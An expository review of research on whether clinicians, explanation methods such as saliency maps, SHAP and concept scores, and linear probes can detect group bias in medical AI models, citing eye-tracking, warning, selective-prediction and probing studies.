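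*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed usable eye-tracking data from 19 of the 38 physicians. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, on which their eyes rested an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. That difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one. The physicians did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice. They seem to have rejected extreme doses mainly by comparing them with the doses they already thought right.

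The simulation measured whether doctors rejected individual recommendations, and the eye tracking showed where they looked while deciding. The unsafe doses were not tied to any particular group of patients, so neither analysis could show whether doctors would recognise a gap between groups.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether such a warning helps. None of the participants were clinicians. The first experiment used 175 university students, and the other two used 198 and 243 people from an online platform. Participants pretended to be doctors and sorted pictures of tissue into "positive" and "negative", according to whether dark or light cells were more common. The task was easy, and an imaginary AI system offered advice on 60 pictures.

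The AI was right about 50 pictures and wrong about the other 10. Those 10 all had the same mix of dark and light cells, which was 40% dark and 60% light in the first experiment. A biased medical model's errors might similarly fall on one kind of patient.

In the first experiment, students misclassified 13% of these pictures while the AI was on if they had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, 20% if they had read the equivalent statement that 80% were correct, and 29% if they had read neither. Only the difference between the first and last groups was significant, and only in the second half of the AI phase. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes lowered the error rate from about 30% to 17%.

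The third experiment was less encouraging. It used the same general warning and added people who worked without AI:

| Group | Errors on the affected pictures, AI on | Errors after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

While the AI was on, the warning made no significant difference. After the AI was turned off, people who had used it without a warning still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, so they had picked up its bias. Warned people did not differ significantly from those who had never used the AI. But they also did not differ significantly from the unwarned group, so the evidence that the warning protected people is weak.

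The experiment also shows that suspecting a model in general can do little to help. More than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed errors, and they put its error rate at about 20% on average, close to the true 16.7%. Yet they followed many of its wrong recommendations on a task that people could do almost perfectly alone. Vicente and Matute asked participants how often the AI was wrong but not which pictures it got wrong. Their experiments therefore measured whether people rejected the AI's recommendations and suspected it in general, but did not test whether they had recognised the pattern in its errors.

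Warnings about bias can also do harm. In a study by Gaba and colleagues, which Vicente and Matute cite, a warning made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

A system could withhold bad advice that clinicians would otherwise follow. Under *selective prediction*, a model gives no answer when one is likely to do harm, and displays a notice that it is abstaining. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The patients again had acute respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The model showed every prediction to 125 clinicians. For the other 134, it replaced wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you".

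A real system would have to abstain on the basis of its own uncertainty. Here the researchers already knew the diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to make the system less perfect. The results below are for the diagnoses on which the model was wrong or withheld its prediction. "Positive" means that the clinician gave the treatment for that condition:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
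|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions removed nearly all the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Clinicians had to confirm that an abstention meant the patient might or might not have the condition, but they may still have treated it as a hint that the patient did not. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other diagnoses. False negatives rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether this difference was significant.

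The experiment measured how clinicians act when a system hides its bad advice, but it did not compare groups of patients. Abstention could itself create a gap between groups. Suppose a model abstains for 10% of ill patients in group A and 30% in group B because its predictions are less certain for group B. If each abstention raises the chance of a missed treatment by 11 percentage points, as it did here, clinicians will miss about one extra patient per 100 ill patients in group A and three in group B. A model could also make wrong predictions with high confidence for one group. It would then not abstain, and clinicians would see those predictions.

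### Why radiologists cannot see a racial gap in an X-ray

A radiologist can check a model's diagnosis by looking at the lungs in a chest X-ray. But according to *From Detection to Mitigation* (Mottez, Fay and colleagues, 2025), radiologists cannot identify a patient's race from the image, though they can sometimes infer sex and roughly estimate age. Neural networks can often identify race, and nobody fully understands how.

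This rules out the kind of check that the 2023 trial gave clinicians. A doctor who sees a pneumonia heatmap on the spine and ribs might realise that the model is responding to age. If a model used whatever features reveal race, a heatmap might highlight an ordinary-looking patch of lung, and the radiologist would not know that anything was wrong.

The performance gap between racial groups is the one radiologists are least able to see, and it may also be the largest. Mottez and colleagues measured how well a model found four conditions without raising false alarms. Averaged over the conditions, its score differed by 1.6 points between the sexes, 4.1 points between older and younger patients, and 8.7 points between racial groups.

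Radiologists can still reject a wrong diagnosis in any individual patient. Finding out whether such errors are more common in one racial group requires adding race from the patients' records and counting the errors in each group. The radiologists' readings may also be biased, which would distort that count. Mottez and colleagues found that eight radiologists disagreed about equally often over white and Asian patients, and concluded that errors in the labels were probably not a major cause of the gaps. But the comparison included no Black patients, and agreement among radiologists does not show that their readings are correct.

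### Group errors that clinicians have reported

The case for relying on clinicians is that they have information the model lacks, because they can examine the patient, ask questions and order another test. In the simulation, that information was enough for intensive-care doctors to stop most of the dangerous doses. Some health workers also say they have noticed errors affecting particular groups in systems they use.

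Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 staff, 28 of them clinicians, at one National Health Service trust in the English West Midlands for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*. A biomedical scientist said staff had found an AI system "under-reading certain cell abnormalities in minority populations" and then had to double-check everything. Staff also reported that voice-based triage tools, which help decide how urgently patients need care, flagged too few people with strong regional accents. One developer had found that a system favoured elderly patients and had retrained it on balanced data.

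These reports are the best evidence that people can recognise a group gap in ordinary work, but it is hard to judge how strong they are. Nouis and colleagues did not measure error rates, so nobody knows how large the gaps were or whether all of them were real. Sixteen participants mentioned misleading recommendations for minority groups. Nouis and colleagues report this as 66.7%, which fits 24 participants rather than 40. Staff with strong views on AI may also have been more willing to take part.

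The examples suggest when people can notice a biased model. Laboratory staff can look at the same cells as the software and see at once whether it missed something. They also handle many samples and may have each patient's details. Anyone who listens to the call can hear an accent. A doctor using a model that predicts heart attacks has none of these advantages, because a missed case may come to light only weeks later, at another hospital.

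Hospitals could also pool the judgements of many clinicians. An administrator told Nouis and colleagues that the trust logs every AI recommendation and whether staff follow or override it. Suppose 5% of a system's recommendations are unsafe in group A and 15% in group B, and doctors override unsafe and safe recommendations at the rates in the intensive-care simulation. They would then override 31.7% of recommendations in group A and 37.1% in group B, so the log could show a pattern that no single doctor had noticed. But the 10-point gap in unsafe recommendations would appear as only a 5.4-point gap in overrides, and the gap in overrides would be smaller still if doctors were worse at spotting unsafe recommendations for group B. If doctors share the model's bias, the log may not show a gap at all.

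Clinicians worry about bias much more often than they report finding it. In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, 62% of 941 academic physicians worried that AI would replicate human biases. This figure reflects general suspicion of AI, not the physicians' ability to detect bias in a particular model.

### The missing experiment

A limited literature search found no study that asked clinicians to determine whether a diagnostic model made more errors in one group than in another. Two studies come fairly close. One of them, *Toward Revealing Nuanced Biases in Medical LLMs* (2025), showed people five medical scenarios with four answers each and asked them to pick the most biased answers. Some scenarios described patients with similar symptoms but a different age, sex or location, so participants could compare answers side by side, which a clinician seeing one patient at a time cannot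 do. In addition, the survey was meant to compare two ways of bringing out bias in language models, not to measure how well people find it.

*Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) involved doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers in correcting training data that represented some groups poorly, and tested how well they understood this kind of bias. Noticing that a finished model performs poorly for older patients is a different task from noticing that a dataset has too few of them.

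Researchers could test directly whether clinicians notice a biased model. They could show clinicians a series of cases with a model's predictions, reveal the true diagnosis after each one, and ask at the end whether the model had done worse for any group. Some clinicians would use a model made to perform worse for one group. Others would use a model with the same overall error rate but no gap between groups, to show how often clinicians report a bias that is not there. Varying the size of the gap and the number of cases would show how large a gap and how many cases clinicians need before their suspicions are reliable.

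## What explanations of predictions reveal

Heatmaps did little to help clinicians catch a biased model, but each clinician saw only a few biased predictions. An auditor can compute explanations for thousands of predictions and compare them. In experiments, this works fairly well for checking a specific suspicion, such as whether a model relies on a tag printed on an X-ray, but badly for finding a problem nobody suspected. Comparing explanations can also completely miss a gap between groups, even when every explanation is correct.

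### Four ways to explain a prediction

A *saliency map* is the kind of heatmap the clinicians saw. The simplest version uses gradients. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the gradient at that pixel is 0.2, and the map shows the size of the gradient at every pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the image changes gradually from black to its final form. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works backward through the network. All these methods require the network's weights. An auditor without the weights can use *occlusion*, which involves covering part of the input and measuring how the score changes.

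*SHAP values* split the difference between one patient's score and the average score among the input features. Suppose a model estimates the risk of a heart attack from chest pain and an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Half of all patients have chest pain and half have an abnormal ECG, independently of each other. The model gives these scores:

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
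|---|---|---|
| No chest pain | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chest pain | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The average score is 0.4. A patient with chest pain and an abnormal ECG scores 0.9, so SHAP has 0.5 to divide. It reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages over whatever is still unknown:

- Chest pain first: the expected score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the ECG then raises it to 0.9. Chest pain adds 0.3 and the ECG 0.2.
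- ECG first: the expected score rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and chest pain then raises it to 0.9. The ECG adds 0.1 and chest pain 0.4.

Averaging the two orders gives 0.35 for chest pain and 0.15 for the ECG, which add up to 0.5. With many features there are too many orders to try, so programs such as KernelSHAP estimate the values from a sample.

SHAP values are harder to interpret when features are correlated, as race and postcode often are. Suppose each perfectly predicts the other and a model uses only postcode. The calculation above would give race a value of zero. Another version of SHAP fills in unknown features with values that fit the known ones. Knowing a person's race then reveals their postcode, so each feature gets half the credit. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that such splits can mislead people about where discrimination comes from. It adds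 that LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one case, is less reliable for minority groups because the data contain few similar cases.

*Concept scores* measure whether a prediction depends on something the auditor names, such as a hospital tag. In the best-known method, TCAV, the auditor collects images with and without the tag and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets using the values in one of the network's layers. The classifier's weights give a direction in that layer. The score is the share of images for which a small step in this direction makes a chosen prediction, such as "arthritis", more likely.

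*Influence functions* rank the training examples by their effect on one prediction. Retraining the network without each example would take too long, so the method estimates the effect:

influence of training example *i* on test case *t* = −*g*ₜ · *H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ.

Here *g*ₜ and *g*ᵢ are the gradients of the loss on the two cases with respect to the weights, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. A negative result means that giving the training example more weight would reduce the loss on the test case. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks.

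### How correct explanations can miss a group gap

Suppose a hospital uses the heart-attack model with a threshold of 0.4, so it flags everyone with chest pain and nobody else. Suppose also that 90% of men with heart attacks have chest pain but only 60% of women with heart attacks do, and that many of the other women have nausea and exhaustion instead. The model would miss 10% of the men with heart attacks and 40% of the women.

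One of the missed women has an abnormal ECG and no chest pain, so she scores 0.1, which is 0.3 below average. SHAP attributes −0.35 to the absence of chest pain and +0.05 to the ECG. This explanation is correct, because the model gave her a low score for lack of chest pain. A man with the same findings would get the same explanation. If sex were an input the model ignored, its SHAP value would be zero for every patient.

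The gap exists because the model never learned what nausea can indicate. Explanations attribute an output only to things that affected it, so they omit patterns the model failed to learn. Simplicity bias can cause such gaps. A cardiologist could check whether nausea affects the score, but only if they already suspected the problem. This check is harder for X-rays, where the missing pattern may not have a name.

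If influence functions show that the ten training examples that most affected a woman's misdiagnosis were all men, that might hint at group bias. But this is weak evidence if men make up 90% of the training data, because ten examples picked at random would all be men 35% of the time.

An auditor who has group labels and true diagnoses can explain the gap between groups instead of single predictions. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) describes dividing the difference in true positive rates between men and women among the input features. In the example, chest pain would get all 30 points, because the ECG never changes whom the model flags. This would help a developer decide what to fix, but it wouldn't help anyone discover the gap, because the auditor has to measure it before dividing it.

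### When the auditor does not know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on models they had deliberately made defective. The models estimated a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They called a model defective if adding this signal to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to that class, and normal if it switched less than 10%.

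They compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted signal. On their similarity scale, unrelated images score close to 0, values of 0.5 to 0.7 are moderate and values above 0.75 are high. The results for hand X-rays that contained the signal were:

| Method | Tag, defective model | Tag, normal model | Blur, defective model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
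| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag in defective models but largely missed the blur. They also highlighted the tag in normal models that did not use it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient map matched the ideal better with a normal model (0.76) than with a defective one (0.71). An auditor who saw a bright tag on a single map could therefore easily mistake a normal model for a defective one.

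These tests assume that the auditor has images containing the signal. An auditor who does not know about the tag may look only at untagged images, so Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of normal and defective models on those. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation, so its maps would hardly have raised suspicion. The maps from the other three methods did differ, with similarities between 0.35 and 0.39, but two normal models trained with different seeds might differ as much, and the researchers report no such comparison. An auditor with a single model would also have no normal one to compare it with.

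Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes when the auditor tested for them, and raised few false alarms. They did not reveal the blur even when the auditor tested for it. Scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, did not differ detectably between normal and defective models, so they did not help detect untested signals. A program that proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of images.

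Influence functions had a similar limitation. If the auditor picked a tagged X-ray, tagged training images ranked higher, but the auditor had to know to pick one. A standard quality check measures how many of the most influential examples belong to the same class as the test case. Defective models even scored better on this check, because the planted signal made images of that class more alike.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. These are the median ratings:

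| Explanation | Not told: normal, defective model | Told: normal, defective model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Concept scores | 4, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Influential examples | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Only people who knew about the signals and saw concept scores rejected the defective model. People who saw saliency maps or concept scores without being told about the signals still rated it one point lower than the normal model, but their rating of 3 was neutral and would probably not stop a hospital from using a model.

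A planted tag is also easier to find than many group gaps, because the defective model responds to it. If people struggle to find a visible object that drives the predictions, they will have more trouble finding a pattern that the model has failed to learn.

### Telling abnormal networks from normal ones

An explanation could contain signs of a defect that people fail to notice. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, avoided this problem by testing explanation methods without people. They collected a reference set of normal networks, trained others that behaved differently, and measured whether each method's explanations differed for the abnormal networks. If a method's explanations do not differ, even a perfectly attentive auditor could not use them to tell the abnormal networks from the normal ones.

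They tried five methods on 24 models. The results depended on how drastic the abnormality was:

| How the network was abnormal | Result |
|---|---|
| It recognised objects by shape more than normal networks do | Existing methods could detect it |
| It trained on images altered to fool it (adversarial training) | Existing methods could detect it |
| It trained on data with some classes missing | No method detected it |

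The networks trained without examples of some classes are the closest match to a model that has learned too little about a group. Having no examples is an extreme shortage, so methods that miss it seem unlikely to detect a milder shortage for a group. The comparison is imperfect because each class of objects has its own label, while men and women with pneumonia share one.

Denain and Steinhardt say that visualisations should expose over-regularised models, but their experiments test this only indirectly. The nearest cases are adversarial training and randomised smoothing, which adds noise to images so that small changes affect the output less. Both make a network's output smoother, as strong regularisation does, so the visualisations' success with adversarial training is mildly encouraging. But adversarial training is a drastic change, and more ordinary choices, such as stronger cropping,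 can harm one class without making the network look unusual overall.

Another test used images containing a *backdoor*, a trigger such as a small patch that someone has trained a network to answer in a particular way. The methods generally failed to distinguish individual images with the trigger from ordinary ones. So an auditor might learn that a network is abnormal without learning which inputs it mishandles, and identifying a group gap requires knowing which inputs those are. The auditor would also need a set of normal networks for comparison, which few outsiders have.

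### Group words in hate speech classifiers

Explanations can reveal group bias more easily when a text names the group. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 variants of explanation methods on models that classify online comments as toxic or not. The models were BERT, a similar model called RoBERTa, and three chat models with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights.

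For each comment, they swapped the word that named a group, for instance "black" for "white", and measured how much the model's probability changed. They then checked whether explanations had given that word a high score in the same comments. For race, the average correlations were:

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B, a chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the direction of the effect | 0.66 | 0.26 |
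| Attention (how strongly the model links words) | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, ignoring direction | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The better methods can flag predictions that depend on the group word, especially in BERT. In the chat model, even the best method accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. KernelSHAP did poorly on both models, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed most of these predictions.

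Explanations also worked better than asking the chat model whether it was biased. Qwen3-4B labeled 86 of its 4,000 predictions as influenced by bias, and swapping the group word affected those 86 less than the others. The average effect of a swap was 5.02 percentage points in the half of the predictions with the highest gradient scores and 0.09 in the other half.

In a small study of 48 comments, the explanation method that human annotators found easiest to understand gave them little help in spotting predictions that depended on race. Occlusion and attention helped more.

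Occlusion's success is unsurprising, because removing a word is nearly the same experiment as replacing it. Both methods require a list of group words, and an auditor who has one can simply swap the words. Occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment for Qwen3-4B because it repeats the calculation for every word, whereas a direct swap needs only one extra calculation for each alternative group.

The negative findings come from comparing whole models. Wang and colleagues trained or prompted several versions of each model, using different methods to reduce bias, and used explanations to rank the versions by how much they relied on group words. No explanation method consistently ranked them as well as measuring the effect of swapping group words in a few hundred comments. Rankings from explanations predicted group gaps in accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate no better than chance.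 But gaps measured directly on the smaller set of comments predicted the test-set gaps no better than the explanations did. The samples may have been too small, or the versions too similar, for any method to succeed.

Another of their results is stronger evidence that a model's reliance on group words and its gaps between groups are separate problems. Adding copies of the training comments with the group words swapped reduced the average effect of a racial swap on BERT's output from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points, but the gap in false negative rates between comments about Black people and comments about white people grew from 10 to 18 points. On this dataset, the gap grew in all four BERT and RoBERTa models, though very little in one, and on a second dataset it grew in three of the four. An explanation of such a model could accurately give "black" a score near zero, and an auditor who took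 that score as a sign of equal treatment would be wrong.

Explanations were more useful during training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the loss whenever an explanation gave a group word a high score. With integrated gradients, this cut BERT's racial gap in false negative rates from 8.9 to 2.1 points and lowered accuracy by one point. But even the version they selected for its small accuracy gap had a gap of 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 for the original model.

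### Combining the maps of many images

Since people often cannot see the signs of sex or race in a medical scan, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, propose a statistical comparison instead of looking at maps one by one. The comparison uses the audited network and two others, one trained to make the same diagnosis from balanced data and one trained to predict the patient's sex. The method has three steps:

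1. Divide each image into regions and rank them by their importance in the saliency map.
2. For each network, take the median rank of every region over the whole test set.
3. Test whether the audited network's ranking resembles that of the sex predictor more than the balanced network's ranking would lead one to expect.

If it does, the audited network is probably using signs of sex. Achara and colleagues tested this on celebrity photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. The resemblance they measured was stable across random seeds and reflected how strongly sex was linked to the label in the training data. Weakening the influence of the suspicious regions when the network processed new images also reduced the worst-served group's disadvantage.

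This is the best evidence that saliency maps can reveal something about groups that nobody can see in a single map. However, the method requires group labels, suitable training data and the means to train two more networks, which rules it out for an output-only audit. Two networks' maps can also highlight the same region for different reasons, so the resemblance is only indirect evidence that one network uses sex. The test checks for reliance on sex, so it could pass a network that ignores sex but has failed to learn how a disease looks in women.

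### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks produce similar false discoveries. Saliency maps, for instance, can still look plausible after someone replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers. Such a network has learned nothing about disease, so its map must look convincing for some other reason, such as the outlines in the image.

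The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with randomised copies. The auditor picks a number that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the correlation between the saliency scores and the actual effect of changing those parts of the image. After computing the same number for *B* randomised copies, the auditor calculates

*p* = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

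If 3 of 100 copies score at least as high as the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 copies, *p* can still fall below 0.05, and no retraining is needed.

The paper tries this on a classifier that uses BERT's internal numbers to judge whether a film review is positive. The classifier did clearly better than guessing at every layer of BERT. But it did not do significantly better at any layer than the same classifier applied to 100 randomised copies of BERT, because the words of a review already reveal much about the opinion. Someone who compared the classifier only with guessing would have attributed this information to BERT's training.

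The test removes one kind of false discovery, but an explanation can pass it and still be incomplete. The paper gives an example in which two parts of a network each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is on. Switching off either part alone changes nothing, so an explanation that mentions only the first part fits the behaviour as well as one that mentions only the second. Similarly, if a network can infer a patient's sex from either breast tissue or bone shape, covering one may leave the output unchanged. An auditor who covered each in turn might wrongly conclude that the network used neither. Covering both at once would expose the mistake, but the auditor would have to think of that combination. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well instead of picking one.

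Randomising a network requires access to its weights, so outside auditors can seldom run the test themselves. They can still ask the developer for the result before relying on a heatmap as evidence.

### The case for explanations in medicine

Post-hoc explanations are computed for a finished model, and critics object that they only approximate what the model does. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, making the model unnecessary. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an approximation can still be useful. Doctors' accounts of their decisions often don't match how they made them, and scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false.

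That reply answers the general objection, but an explanation's usefulness depends on the task. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency maps than with the AI's predictions alone. With the maps, they followed more of the correct predictions and overruled more of the wrong ones. The 2023 trial of a biased model found a smaller benefit that could have been due to chance. Maps can therefore help some experts with individual patients, but a hospital would have to test whether they help its own staff.

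Explanations can also help people predict how a model will respond to a change in its input, another benefit that Hatherley and colleagues defend. A doctor who learns that the heart-attack model depends on chest pain can predict that patients without chest pain will get low scores. If the doctor also knows that women more often have heart attacks without chest pain, they could rightly suspect the group gap. This use seems sound to the extent that the explanation is accurate, though the crucial fact about women comes from the doctor.

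Developers can use explanations to check a suspicion about a visible signal, as Adebayo and colleagues recommend. They need images that contain the signal and should look at the explanation for the class the signal is thought to favour. Maps often highlighted a tag that normal models ignored, so developers should also add and remove the signal to see whether the prediction changes.

Hatherley and colleagues concede that explanations may not reliably detect spurious correlations. They list the inability to detect discrimination among the problems with opaque models, but the benefits they defend mostly concern other problems. To the objection that explanations can be biased, they reply that human explanations can be biased too. That may be a fair reason not to ban explanations of model predictions, but it does not make them more useful for finding a gap between groups.

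Their more practical suggestion is to combine explanations with information about how the developer built the system, what it did to avoid bias, how reliable the system is and where it is known to fail. The most useful part of this information for finding a gap between groups would be each group's error rates, which do not depend on explaining any prediction.

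## Reading group information inside a network

An auditor who has a network's weights can check whether the numbers it computes between input and output contain information about a patient's sex or race. They often do, even when nobody trained the network to recognise either. This is a reason to investigate further, but it does not show that the network's diagnoses depend on sex or race.

### What a linear probe measures

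Each layer of a network turns its input into a new list of numbers, called *activations*. In an image network, the last list before the output often has about 1,000 numbers. The final layer multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for a disease. A *linear probe* is a classifier that works the same way, but an auditor trains it to predict something else from the same list, such as the patient's sex, without changing the network's own weights. The network *encodes* sex if the probe works on new patients, and *uses* sex if changing the encoded information changes the network's output.

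Suppose the last list has only two numbers, *a* and *b*:

| Patient | *a*, *b* | Probe: *a* − *b* | Network 1: *a* + *b* | Network 2: 1.2*a* + 0.8*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill man | 3, 1 | 2 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Healthy man | 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Ill woman | 1, 3 | −2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Healthy woman | 0, 2 | −2 | 2 | 1.6 |

The probe identifies everyone's sex correctly. Network 1 encodes sex, but its scores do not depend on it, since men and women in the same state of health get the same score. Network 2 gives *a* more weight than *b*, which raises men's scores by 0.8 compared with women's. At a threshold of 4, Network 2 detects the ill man and misses the ill woman. The probe gives the same result for both networks because it does not use their final weights.

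An auditor can tell the networks apart by removing the information. If the auditor replaces both numbers with their average, *a* − *b* becomes zero for everyone. Network 1's scores do not change, but Network 2 now gives both ill patients a score of 4 and both healthy patients a score of 2, so Network 2 had been using sex.

### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from nine collections of X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The networks also worked on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

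The researchers could not find out how the networks recognised race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the recorded diseases reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Bone density differs somewhat between racial groups on average, but the networks still reached an AUROC of about 0.95 for Black patients when the brightest parts of the X-rays, such as bone, were removed. They could also recognise race in images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was visible. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray was almost as informative as the whole. A developer therefore cannot remove information about race by cropping or covering part of the image.

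In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, labelled the sex, age and race of patients in 480 chest X-rays. A probe on a large pretrained network outperformed them.

Some kinds of image reveal race less clearly. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less accurately, and even less so at other institutions. The predictions of race seemed to depend on other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

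Researchers had trained most of these networks to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues also applied a probe to networks trained only to detect disease, and could read race from those too. They concluded that such networks might base diagnoses on race without anyone noticing.

### Why a successful probe does not prove use

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested whether that conclusion follows. They repeated the probe on several versions of one architecture, including some that could not have learned to use race for diagnosis. These are the AUROCs for identifying each group in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public dataset:

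| What the network had learned before probing | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on X-rays, but the probe predicted race from its activations just as well as from those of the disease detectors. General features such as textures evidently carry the information. For sex, the probe scored above 0.90 on all three trained networks. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test that never misses a disease but has an unknown rate of false alarms. An auditor can therefore rule out a problem if the probe fails to predict the group, but learns little if it succeeds.

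They then trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together, and looked at the directions in which its activations varied most. The first direction mainly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. This resembles Network 1, where *a* − *b* gives sex and *a* + *b* gives disease. However, they judged partly by eye which attribute each direction matched, which could miss weak links. Statistical tests did find some association between race and the disease scores.

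At a shared threshold, the CheXpert disease detector wrongly cleared 23% of Black patients with abnormal X-rays, compared with 20% of white patients. This difference vanished once the researchers resampled the test set so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. After the same resampling, however, the network still caught only 72% of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) cases in Black patients, compared with 78% in white patients. Both outputs came from the same network and the same activations, so an auditor could not have used the probe to tell which gap would persist.

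*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* found that activations differed more by sex and race in a pretrained X-ray network than in an ordinary disease detector. The pretrained network therefore encodes this information more strongly, but the finding doesn't show that it uses the information to make predictions.

### Changing the encoding and watching the gap

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, measured a model's use of group information more directly. They gave a disease detector a second output that predicted the patient's age. During training, this output's errors also adjusted the layers that both outputs shared, and the researchers multiplied these adjustments by a number they chose. A positive number made the shared layers encode age more strongly, a negative number made age harder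 to read from them, and zero gave an ordinary disease detector.

They used 25 multipliers with five random seeds each, giving 125 networks. For each network, they measured how far a probe's guesses of age were from the truth, and how much the disease detector's performance changed with age. If the group gap consistently shrinks as the age information weakens, the network has probably been using age as a shortcut. They call this *shortcut testing*.

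Brown and colleagues checked the method by changing the training data for pleural effusion. In one version they dropped many older patients without the condition and younger patients with it, which strengthened the link between age and disease. In another they matched the ages:

| Training data | Average age difference, patients with and without effusion | Correlation between probe error and gap |
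|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 years | −0.22 |
| Link strengthened | 11 years | −0.67 |
| Ages matched | about 0 | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means the gap was smaller when age was harder to read from the network. As expected, the sign of a shortcut was strongest where the researchers had deliberately created one.

The experiment also showed that a probe's accuracy alone reveals little about how much a network's performance varies with age. Brown and colleagues selected networks from which a probe could predict age to within about nine years on average. Performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on matched data, and by 47% per decade in those trained on the data with the strengthened link.

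In a test on diagnosing enlarged hearts, networks that encoded race more strongly tended to have a larger gap between racial groups (a correlation of 0.47). Some networks had a smaller gap than the ordinary network and were just as accurate, so reducing the encoding of race need not make diagnosis worse.

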